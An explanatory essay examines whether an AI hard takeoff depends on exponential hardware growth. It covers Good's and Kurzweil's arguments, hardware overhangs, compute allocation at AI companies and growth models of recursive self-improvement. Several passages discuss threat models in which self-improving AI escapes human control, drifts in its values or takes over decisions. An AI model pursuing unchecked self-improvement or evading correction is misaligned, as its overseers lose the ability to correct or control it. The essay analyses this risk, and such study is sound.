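# Hard takeoff: does it depend on exponential hardware growth, and is it the main existential risk from AI?

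## What is a hard takeoff, and why is it linked to hardware growth?

An AI "takeoff" is the period in which AI rises from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A hard takeoff, also called a fast takeoff or "FOOM", takes about a year or less. Early writers meant something quicker, and *AI Takeoff*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, gives minutes, days or months. A soft takeoff lasts years or decades. Nobody has seen either kind, so arguments for and against a hard takeoff rest on models, analogies and, more recently, measurements of how much AI systems contribute to AI research.

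Two claims about hard takeoffs are common. One is that a hard takeoff could happen only if computing hardware kept growing exponentially. The other is that it is the main way AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A world in which people survive but can never again decide anything important would count as an existential catastrophe.

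The usual proposed cause of a hard takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a small example in a 2008 blog post that reappears in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Suppose a programmer asks an AI to improve the algorithm it uses to store and retrieve its memories. If it succeeds, it can install the new algorithm in itself and tackle the next problem with a better memory. Yudkowsky wanted to reserve the term for systems that rewrite their own thinking in this way. Farming and science, by contrast, gave people better tools and more knowledge but did not change their neural circuitry. The wider sense of the term also covers a company whose AI systems write the code and run the experiments for its next model.

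### Good's argument

The idea is older than the microprocessor. The statistician I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and the core of it fits into four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
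3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. The better machines would be better designers too, and the repetition would produce an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good did not spell out the repetition in step 4. He went from step 3 to the explosion with the word "unquestionably", and this is the weak point in his argument. The first three steps hold for any machine that meets the definition, but an explosion also requires that the gains from each round do not shrink too quickly. Some self-improving programs have stalled because their gains did shrink. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can speed itself up by processing its own code, but after one round it has nothing left to improve.

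None of the four steps involves the price, speed or number of computer parts. A "better" machine could be the same hardware running a better program. The steps would be the same even if chip production had stopped permanently when the first ultraintelligent machine was switched on.

An earlier sketch, Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), does involve hardware. In it, people educate the machine, teach it how it works and ask it to design a "far more economical and larger machine". A larger machine needs more components, but the machine's own design creates that demand, so no outside trend in computing is required. "More economical", by contrast, suggests getting more out of less. Good also thought that better programming techniques were speeding up AI work at the time more than better computers were.

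He counted components only to estimate the hardware the first such machine would need. He compared the roughly ten billion neurons of the human cortex, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites, with future electronic parts about a million times as fast as a neuron. He guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978, but by 1965 he would say only that it was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. Both forecasts failed. Their failure does not refute his argument, which is about what would happen once such a machine existed.

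### Kurzweil's law and the Singularity

The link to hardware growth comes mostly from a different tradition. Gordon Moore, later chairman of the chip maker Intel, observed in the 1970s that engineers could fit twice as many transistors on an integrated circuit every 24 months, a pattern known as Moore's law. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, treats Moore's law as part of a broader pattern in all evolution, biological and technological. In Kurzweil's account, each stage supplies the methods that create the next, so progress speeds up. Success also attracts more resources, so the growth rate increases. When one technique reaches its limit, another takes over.

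As evidence, Kurzweil plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculating machines and computers from across the twentieth century. This measure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. He counted the integrated circuit as the fifth technology to continue the trend, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 but computing to keep improving.

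*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recounts that Kurzweil has repeatedly forecast an AI that can do everything a human can by 2029. He expects that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines, an event he calls the Singularity. These dates would lose their support if computing stopped getting cheaper, but Good's four-step argument doesn't depend on that trend.

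Yudkowsky (2007) sorted ideas about the Singularity into three schools. "Accelerating Change", Kurzweil's school, holds in its strong form that technology follows smooth and usually exponential curves, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive. "Intelligence Explosion", the school of Good and Yudkowsky himself, holds in its strong form that each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction. "Event Horizon" holds that nobody can predict what happens after smarter-than-human minds appear. The milder versions of these ideas support each other, but the strong versions conflict. For example, anyone who forecasts 2099 by extending Moore's law smoothly past the arrival of superhuman AI is denying the intelligence explosion, which would make progress faster than the curve predicts.

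If anything, steady exponential hardware growth fits poorly with the idea of a hard takeoff. How did people come to see it as a condition for one?

Hard takeoff is linked to hardware growth partly because the word "singularity" has been used for both. Kurzweil's history of the term lists Good's intelligence explosion among its precursors. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, says that later authors, including Kurzweil, called the intelligence explosion the Singularity. This is a mild case of what Yudkowsky had complained about in 2007, when he objected to people mashing the different schools of thought into "Singularity paste".

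The two stories also overlap in substance. Kurzweil imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, who would make themselves more intelligent still. This is Good's loop, reached through hardware growth. In his youth, Yudkowsky had argued for the explosion directly from Moore's law, asking what would happen when computers did the research if computing power doubles every eighteen months. By 2008 he found this argument "horrifyingly naive" and kept only the idea that the future contains a feedback loop that the past lacked.

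### How fast is FOOM?

Yudkowsky's December 2008 definition of a hard takeoff has three parts. The rise in AI capability is fast, taking weeks or hours rather than years or decades. It is local, meaning that a single AI pulls ahead of everything else. It ends with a system that can quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated him, objected mainly to the claim that the rise would be local, while most other critics objected to the claim that it would be fast.

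Later in the debate, Yudkowsky loosened the time scale, writing that a FOOM that took two years would still be enough for his argument. Two years exceeds the one-year limit for a hard takeoff, so some of what he and Hanson argued about was a slower event. Yudkowsky reasoned in serial operations, the steps a processor performs one after another. A 2-gigahertz chip performs about 10^15 of them in a week, 10^17 in two years and 10^19 in a century, and he saw no reason for self-improvement to settle at a pace that humans would find comfortable. In the same passage, he described improvements carrying the AI to "near the limits of their current hardware", so the best-known advocate of the hard takeoff was describing a software event on existing machines.

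Opinion on takeoff speed has never divided cleanly into camps. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who succeeded Hanson as the leading advocate of the gradual view, still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### Exponential, accelerating and infinite growth

Much of the confusion also comes from using "exponential" for any fast growth. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, whereas in accelerating growth the doubling time shrinks. If it shrinks fast enough, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. In the table, all three patterns start at a level of 1 and take 12 months to double for the first time. The table gives the month in which each reaches higher levels.

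| Level reached | Doubling time constant (12, 12, 12, 12 …) | Doubling time shrinking (12, 6, 4, 3 …) | Doubling time halving (12, 6, 3, 1.5 …) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 24 | 18 | 18 |
| 8 | 36 | 22 | 21 |
| 16 | 48 | 25 | 22.5 |
| 1,024 | 120 | about 35 | just under 24 |

The middle pattern speeds up forever but never reaches infinity in a finite time, because the sum 12 + 6 + 4 + 3 + … grows without limit. In the last column, the sum never exceeds 24 months, so every level, however high, is reached within two years. Yudkowsky's discarded argument has this form when taken literally. The first doubling takes 18 months, the second 9 and the third 4.5, and continuing the pattern leads to infinity after 36 months.

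Mathematically, the difference is in how growth depends on the level already reached. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a bond. If an investor spends the interest each year, the returns add up in a straight line, y = m·t. If the investor reinvests it, growth is proportional to the total, dy/dt = m·y, which gives the exponential y = e^(m·t). If growth is instead proportional to the square of the level, dy/dt = m·y², then from a starting level y₀ the solution is y = y₀ / (1 − m·y₀·t), which becomes infinite at t = 1/(m·y₀). The halving column shows this last case. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so a real process would hit some limit first. Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could describe a self-improving AI by solving such equations.

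Kurzweil recorded doubling times that fell from three years to two and then to one, which means that growth was accelerating. He explicitly said that growth rates "remain finite", so the popular picture of his Singularity as a curve that goes to infinity is less precise than his own account.

Whether any of the three patterns amounts to a hard takeoff depends on how many doublings fit into the year. Ability that doubled every month would grow 4,096-fold in twelve months, even if the doubling time never shortened. Moore's law, at 24 months per doubling, multiplies the transistors on a chip by about 1.4 in a year. AI companies can expand their computing power faster than that by buying more chips, but the historical trend alone adds little during a twelve-month takeoff compared with the growth accumulated over the preceding decades.

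### Three readings of the hardware claim

"A hard takeoff depends on exponential hardware growth" can therefore mean three quite different things.

The claim that a hard takeoff depends on exponential hardware growth can mean three things. The first is that nobody would have reached human-level AI without decades of exponential growth in computing. This is very plausible, and it concerns when a takeoff could begin. The second is that a takeoff needs a very large number of chips at the start, perhaps far more than one human-level AI requires. Such a surplus is known as a hardware overhang. The third is that the number of chips must keep growing during the takeoff.

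Only the claim about continued growth is in dispute here. Suppose a company has a human-level AI and a million chips on the first of January, and never gets another chip. The claims about history and starting stock are compatible with its AI being far beyond human ability by the end of December, but the claim about continued growth rules this out.

Any hardware growth that a hard takeoff needs might come from an outside trend or from the AI itself. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three cases. In a software intelligence explosion, better software alone is enough for rapid and accelerating progress. An "AI-technology" explosion also needs AI to design better chips, though not to expand chip production. A "full-stack" explosion needs AI to improve software, chip design and chip production. A new model needs only a training run, which takes much less time than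 building the factories needed to expand chip production. If only the full-stack version works, a hard takeoff requires hardware growth, and the time it takes to build factories makes a takeoff within a year much harder.

"Compute" can mean either physical compute or effective compute. Physical compute is the computing power of the chips in use. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computation a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If researchers halve the computation a task requires, effective compute doubles with no new chips. A takeoff needs fast-growing effective compute almost by definition, and people easily go from there to the disputed claim that it needs fast-growing physical compute. Muehlhauser (2012) defines intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used, so a system that achieves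 twice as much on twice the chips is no more intelligent.

The chips also do different jobs. Training compute produces a finished model, experimental compute tests research ideas, and inference compute runs finished models, including any that work as researchers. A company with a fixed stock of chips can move them between these jobs. Once training ends, the same chips can run many copies of the new model, but a chip that is running an AI researcher isn't available for that researcher's experiments. The best argument that a hard takeoff needs continued hardware growth is that researchers with more ideas than chips to test them on may gain little from working faster.

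### Why the two claims need separate answers

The speed of a takeoff does not determine whether it ends well. Yudkowsky described two outcomes of FOOM. By default, researchers with shallow insight build a system whose values drift as it modifies itself and then become fixed. In the desired case, the builders guarantee that its values persist through every self-modification. Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who brought "Singularity" into this debate, agreed with Good about the runaway, but in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) he quoted Good's condition and rejected the idea that people could control the result. He wrote that such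 a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Some definitions of hard takeoff, or Foom, include the catastrophe it might cause. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a critic's essay, defines Foom as an explosion within days or hours, after which the AI goes on to "dismantle humanity". This definition rules out a harmless Foom, so the claim that Foom is the main danger becomes partly true by definition.

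AI could pose an existential risk whether or not a hard takeoff depends on hardware growth. If a hard takeoff needs a growing stock of chips, a worldwide freeze on chip production would rule it out, but AI systems running on existing chips could still take over economic and political decisions over thirty years. If it needs no new chips, a freeze would not prevent it, and the outcome would depend on the AI system's goals and on who, if anyone, could still correct the system.

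## Could the chips that already exist be enough?

If chip production froze, AI companies would still have their existing chips, which might be enough for a hard takeoff. Training a large model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a company that had just trained the first human-level AI would have a hardware overhang, meaning enough chips to run a great many copies at once, or fewer copies at higher speed.

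Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, gave two reasons why a surplus like this could make a takeoff fast. A brain runs at a fixed rate, whereas software can run faster on faster hardware. People can also copy software. She added that if software rather than hardware is what limits AI, there may be enough hardware by the time someone writes the program to run it at far more than human speed.

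### How many copies could one cluster run?

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned, and a token is a word or a piece of a word. Running a model takes about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6, because after each forward pass the computer also works backwards through the network to calculate how every parameter should change, and this backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward one. A chip could therefore generate about three tokens in the time it needs to train on one.

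Here is an illustrative example. A company trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 90 days, which is about 3.9 million tokens a second. When training ends, the company uses the same chips to run the model. If they work at the same utilisation, meaning the same fraction of their peak speed, they generate three times as many tokens, or about 11.6 million a second. At 50 tokens a second for each copy, the cluster runs about 230,000 copies. With D training tokens, a training time of T seconds and a speed of s tokens a second per copy, the formula is

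copies = 3D / (T · s)

The number of copies doesn't depend on the model's size, because a model ten times as large needs ten times as many chips to train in the same 90 days, and each copy needs ten times as much compute to run. More training tokens or a shorter training run would make the overhang larger. The copies also work 168 hours a week rather than 40, so if each one matched a human researcher hour for hour, they would do the work of nearly a million people.

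The real number of copies would be lower than 230,000, possibly by a lot, because a model writes its tokens one after another and the chips spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory instead of calculating. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed a utilisation of 15–35% for the main phase of training. For reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model generates a lot of text, they assumed 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in an appendix. If running the copies resembles reinforcement learning, the 230,000 falls to about 100,000 with the main-text range and about 32,000 with the appendix range, taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale. These percentages were assumptions for estimating the cost of training runs, so they give only a rough idea of the correction.

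Memory also limits the number of copies. Each copy stores intermediate results for all the text it is working with, which is a lot for an AI researcher working on a large codebase. The longer the text, the fewer copies fit on the chips. Relating each new token to all the earlier ones also takes computation that the rule of 2 operations leaves out.

One useful worker may also require several copies of a model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced a family of models in July, describes an "ultra" setting that runs four agents in parallel by default. Engineers can recover some of these losses. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) attributes the family's lower costs to optimisations in the models and in how the company runs them.

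Counting actual chips gives a similar result. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At 10% utilisation, it could generate about 50 tokens a second from a hypothetical model that uses a trillion parameters for each token, which is enough to run one copy. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. OpenAI could therefore have run about 1.7 million copies of such a model if it had used all its computing power for this. But the first human-level AI could need much more computation. If it had to explore a thousand lines of reasoning for each one it used, the same chips could run about 1,700 copies.

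### Late software and early software

The best-known argument about hardware overhangs comes from Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). The paper considers versions of a forecast by several AI researchers that hardware would become cheaper and more powerful until it exceeded the human brain, that somebody would write the software within about two decades after that, and that human-level AI would therefore probably arrive before 2060.

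Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarised a joint talk on the subject. Critics of the forecast usually attack its second step, because having cheap hardware doesn't mean anyone knows how to write the program. Since 1970, computing capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Sandberg suspected a serial bottleneck, because progress needs rare insights and researchers have to wait for the results of one experiment before moving on. If so, 10,000 people working for one year probably can't achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten.

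The shape of the takeoff then depends on whether hardware or software comes last. If software comes last, computers keep improving for years while researchers look for the missing ideas. By the time they find them, there is far more hardware than one human-level AI needs, so its builders can immediately run many copies, or fast ones, and the takeoff is sharp. If software comes early, the first human-level AI needs about the biggest machine its builders can afford. That leaves little hardware for more copies, so the takeoff at first goes no faster than hardware growth. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth.

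Sandberg's argument nearly reverses the claim that a hard takeoff depends on exponential hardware growth. He argues that a soft takeoff would move at the pace of Moore's law. A hard takeoff would need decades of hardware growth beforehand, but it could continue even if chip production stopped the day it began. Sandberg also suggested that people could deliberately slow Moore's law in advance to keep the overhang small, though he wondered who would want to.

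There is a tension in this argument, however, because the bottleneck that delays the software would also slow the takeoff that follows. If insights are so rare that ten times as many people can't find them ten times as fast, then adding 230,000 artificial researchers won't produce a proportional number of insights either. Faster copies would help more than extra ones, since a researcher who thinks at ten times human speed gets through ten years of thinking in one. But the experiments wouldn't speed up to match, and a model can write tokens only so fast because each depends on the one before.

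The early-software case also needs updating. Sandberg imagined that running the first human-level AI would take the largest machine available. With current methods, training it would take a very large cluster, but running a copy would take only a small fraction of that. Even a company with no money left after training would have an overhang, because it could use the same cluster to run many copies. An early takeoff could therefore begin with a jump, although a smaller one than if hardware had built up for another twenty years.

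### What the chips are doing now

AI companies can find a use for nearly every chip they have, and they are buying more as fast as they can. In this respect the present looks like Sandberg's early-software case. Anthropic's IPO filing described a "compute-constrained environment" in which customers want more than it can supply, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the company has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 budget.

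But a company can reassign chips that are already in use. The size of the jump depends on how many chips it could move to running AI researchers, and companies disclose little about how they divide their chips among uses. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's 2024 spending combine reports of the company's total computing costs with Epoch's own estimates of what the released models cost to train. Denain and Wu extended the comparison to MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their R&D compute spending in their listing documents. The figures for Anthropic are partly estimates by Tom's Hardware.

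| Company and period | Known or estimated division of compute costs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Final training runs: 9.6% of about $5 billion in R&D compute | Denain and Wu |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | Final training runs: 22.6% of $141 million in R&D compute | Denain and Wu |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | Final training runs: 12.3% of $216 million in R&D compute | Denain and Wu |
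| OpenAI, 2025 | Roughly half R&D, half inference for its products | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Paying customers: at most 27%. Training, research and internal use: at least 66% | Tom's Hardware |

Most R&D compute therefore goes to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the company never releases, rather than to the final training runs of released models. These percentages are shares of spending. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of computation is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending.

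Diverting chips from customers would free less compute for research than one might expect, at least at Anthropic. If the company had stopped serving both paying and free users in the first half of 2026, its research compute would have grown by about half, judging by cost. A much larger increase in the number of AI researchers would have to come from chips already used for R&D.

Until recently, running AI assistants took up very little of that R&D compute. In its July announcement, OpenAI said that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference, meaning its own models writing code for its staff, had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't give the starting or current share, but the starting share must have been 1% or less, because a share can't exceed 100%. Total token use by agents inside the company grew about 22-fold over the same period. That figure also covers teams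 such as sales and finance, which may partly explain the slower growth. OpenAI cautioned that neither number measures research progress.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. That is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher at work. OpenAI probably has the chips to run many times more agents. But the paper also reports that agents still need significant human steering, especially on complex tasks, so many of the extra agents would be waiting for a person to direct them. Agents that could work alone would remove that limit, and OpenAI could then make use of many more of them on the chips it already has.

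A developer could switch its existing chips to new work quickly. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by a further 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. The episode shows that chips can be reassigned within a week, although moving them from training one model to training another is easier than rebuilding a research programme around AI workers.

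A leading company could also try to get chips that others now use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced AI developers together probably used less than half. SpaceX already rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. One company's supply could grow this way even if the world's total did not, though the chips' other users would have to give them up or be outbid.

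### A jump in research labour

No company would use all its chips to run AI researchers, because the researchers would then have nothing to run experiments on. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario for the coming years, projects that the leading company in 2027 will use only 5–10% of its compute to run AI researchers, with 35% for their experiments and 20% for synthetic data. The right split is hard to know. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models inference and experiments as separate inputs to better algorithms, and lists the way companies divide their R&D spending as one of the biggest unknowns.

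Even a small share of a cluster could greatly increase a company's research labour. Suppose a company with 1,000 human researchers uses a tenth of the cluster in the earlier example to run 23,000 copies, and each copy does half as much work as a person. Its research labour rises from 1,000 to the equivalent of 12,500 people, perhaps within days. If progress rose in proportion to labour, the company would make 12.5 years of progress at the old pace in the next year, which might be enough for a hard takeoff with no further acceleration. If progress rose only with the square root of labour, it would make about 3.5 years of progress.

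But the jump happens only once, because a month later the same chips are still running the same 23,000 copies. If the easiest ideas are found first, progress then begins to slow again. For progress to keep speeding up without more chips, the copies have to find improvements that let those chips do the work of more or better researchers.

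## Can better software alone make progress accelerate?

When AI systems do all of a company's research, each software improvement lets the same chips run more AI researchers but also makes the next improvement harder to find. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

### The growth equation

Economists who study innovation often compare the two effects with this equation:

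Ȧ = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of software, which doubles when the same chips can do twice as much research work. Ȧ is the speed at which A rises. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers at work, and δ is a constant that sets the units. The two exponents have these meanings:

- λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they go only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.
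- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed team improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time the software doubles.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, Ȧ/A = δ · R^λ / A^β. If a company has a fixed number of human researchers, R stays the same while A^β rises, so the growth rate falls. To keep it steady, the company has to keep hiring.

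Suppose instead that AI does all the research. Research effort is then the number of chips, C, multiplied by how much research each chip can do, so R = C · A. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes this substitution and holds C constant. The growth rate becomes

Ȧ/A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio r = λ/β, known as the returns to research. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If r equals 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, growth slows down. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses the same equation and reaches the same condition for acceleration.

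Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate the threshold in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* with an AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, its efficiency doubles, so the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this pattern continued, efficiency would reach infinity after 8 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second, the number of AIs grows faster than the number of papers each doubling requires.

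The number of chips affects how fast this process runs, but not whether it accelerates. With λ at 1, a company with twice as many chips moves twice as fast, and its r is the same. No term for hardware growth appears in the equation, because of four assumptions:

- AI does all the research, so no step has to wait for a person.
- Researchers are the only input, so they don't need chips for experiments.
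- Doubling the efficiency of the software is as useful as doubling the number of researchers.
- r stays constant, so there is always another improvement to find at a predictable cost.

If any of these four assumptions is wrong, a growing supply of chips might matter after all. The model also adds more AI researchers without making them smarter, so *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion". The paper treats this as something of a lower bound because AIs could also work on raising their own intelligence, and would presumably do whichever helped more, but it is a lower bound only if the four assumptions hold.

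### Acceleration and speed

Under the equation, each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. When λ is 1 and r is 2, this factor is about 0.71. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next four take about 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months, so all five take about 34 months. The table shows how long five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, would take for several values of r and several starting speeds.

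| r (with λ = 1) | First doubling takes 12 months | First doubling takes 4.5 months | First doubling takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 months | 13 months | 2.8 months |
| 1.2 | 48 months | 18 months | 4.0 months |
| 1 | 60 months | 23 months | 5.0 months |
| 0.8 | 87 months | 33 months | 7.3 months |

An r above 1 makes progress accelerate, but that isn't enough for a hard takeoff, which depends as much on the starting speed as on r. If software initially takes 12 months to double, it improves only twofold in the first year with an r of 2. With an r of 1.2 and the same start, the curve goes to infinity, but only after about nine years. If software initially takes one month to double and r is 0.8, it improves 32-fold in just over seven months, even though progress slows throughout.

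The 4.5-month column is based on estimates, cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, of how quickly software improvements alone have recently been doubling training efficiency. That is the pace before AI takes over the research. Full automation would bring a jump in research labour, which could make the first doubling much shorter.

A lower λ makes the acceleration gentler. If λ is 0.3 and r is still 2, each doubling takes 90% as long as the last, and five doublings from a 12-month start take about 49 months instead of 34.

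The question of whether improvements can sustain further improvements is older than these models. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called this "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning the extra thinking an AI gains by using its current thinking to get better algorithms, faster processors or more computing power. He compared it to the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Such a reaction dies out if k, the average number of neutrons that result from each neutron, is below 1, and grows if k is above 1.

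Yudkowsky described three cases. In the "fizzle", with k below 1, exponentially more computation improves performance only linearly, and reinvesting the gains soon yields almost nothing. In the "combustion", with k just above 1, AI gradually speeds up an economy that was already growing exponentially. In the "explosion", with k far above 1, an AI can reinvest its gains quickly, "without the need to build new chip factories first". His k isn't the same as r, since a reactor grows exponentially at any constant k above 1, while software does so when r is exactly 1.

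Fermi's reactor also shows why the starting speed matters. With k at 1.0006, its output doubled only every two minutes because the reaction depended on a small fraction of neutrons that came out late. If k had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, Yudkowsky notes, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. *Why AI may not foom* makes the fair objection that the comparison gives no idea of how long an AI's improvement cycle would take. It also states the threshold at r = 1 informally, as whether each doubling of software takes more or less than twice as much work as the last.

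The essay estimates that the cycle would be very slow. In its example, an AI matches the world's whole AI research community after 80 years of research. The AI then adds one year's worth of research to those 80 each year, so its software improves by little more than 1% a year and takes over half a century to double in quality. But this assumes that software quality is proportional to the years of research behind it. In practice, the computation that AI software needs for a given result has been halving in months.

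### Estimating r from past research

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything. If growth has been steady, r is the growth rate of software divided by that of research effort. Eth and Davidson give a rough example for algorithms of all kinds. The median class of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4.

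For specific fields, they rely mostly on Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), which compares the progress of several kinds of software with the research that went into them.

| Kind of software | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | – |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under given limits) | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
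| Reinforcement learning (how little practice a system needs) | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Satisfiability solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Algorithms in general (Eth and Davidson's rough figure) | 4 | – |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but only the range for satisfiability solvers is entirely above 1. The estimate for computer chess, the field with the best data, is below 1. Eth and Davidson give the most weight to computer vision, and report that unpublished analysis by Epoch AI suggests an r at least as high for large language models.

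Even these wide ranges may understate the uncertainty. The number of researchers in a field is a crude measure of effort because it ignores how good they are and what other resources they have. Researchers may also join a field because it is already advancing, so the growth in their numbers may be partly a result of the progress. *Estimating Idea Production* could not correct for this even for chess. It also warns that simply dividing one growth rate by the other probably overstates the returns for chess by a lot, and Eth and Davidson got their figure of 4 this way. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* adds that the simple model overstates the case for acceleration if some of a field's gains came from software progress elsewhere.

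Eth and Davidson think the figures are too low for two other reasons. The figures mostly leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting or software that lets a model use tools. They also measure efficiency, whereas new abilities have done more to make AI useful. Correcting for each of these might double r, so Eth and Davidson's best guess is that r is about 1 to 4.

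That range comes from decades in which hardware kept improving, so it may not apply if chip production freezes. More computing power let researchers run more experiments and invent algorithms for each new scale of hardware, where nobody had yet found the easy improvements. With a fixed set of chips, they would have to keep looking for improvements at the same scales after finding the easy ones. Hardware growth may therefore have raised the measured r, since the equation doesn't account for it. Eth and Davidson cut their estimate to about 0.5 to 2 for this reason. They conclude that self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware is "at least decently likely", though they aren't confident either way.

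Training time could also limit the acceleration. If every new generation of AI takes months to train, faster research won't produce a new generation every week. Eth and Davidson reply that a company can spend part of its efficiency gains on shorter training. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for a more capable model. Using gains this way delays the acceleration but doesn't necessarily stop it.

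### How far could it go?

No software can improve forever on the same chips, so r must eventually fall to zero. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) adds a ceiling to the model and simulates what happens after AI takes over all of a company's research. The stock of chips never grows. Each run of the simulation draws its inputs at random from these ranges:

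| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Exponent for extra research labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last exponent replaces λ. It is lower than in the earlier examples because it also accounts for the limited computing power available for experiments.

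To estimate the immediate speed-up, Forethought assumed that 30 AIs replace each researcher at the company, and that each AI is as capable as a human researcher but thinks 30 times as fast. Research labour then grows 900-fold, but the growth equation gives a speed-up of only about 15, because the extra researchers get in each other's way and have no extra chips for experiments. Other researchers put the same scenario to five AI researchers, whose answers implied a speed-up of 10 or 28, depending on the wording of the question. Forethought chose a cautious median of 8, because earlier AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements.

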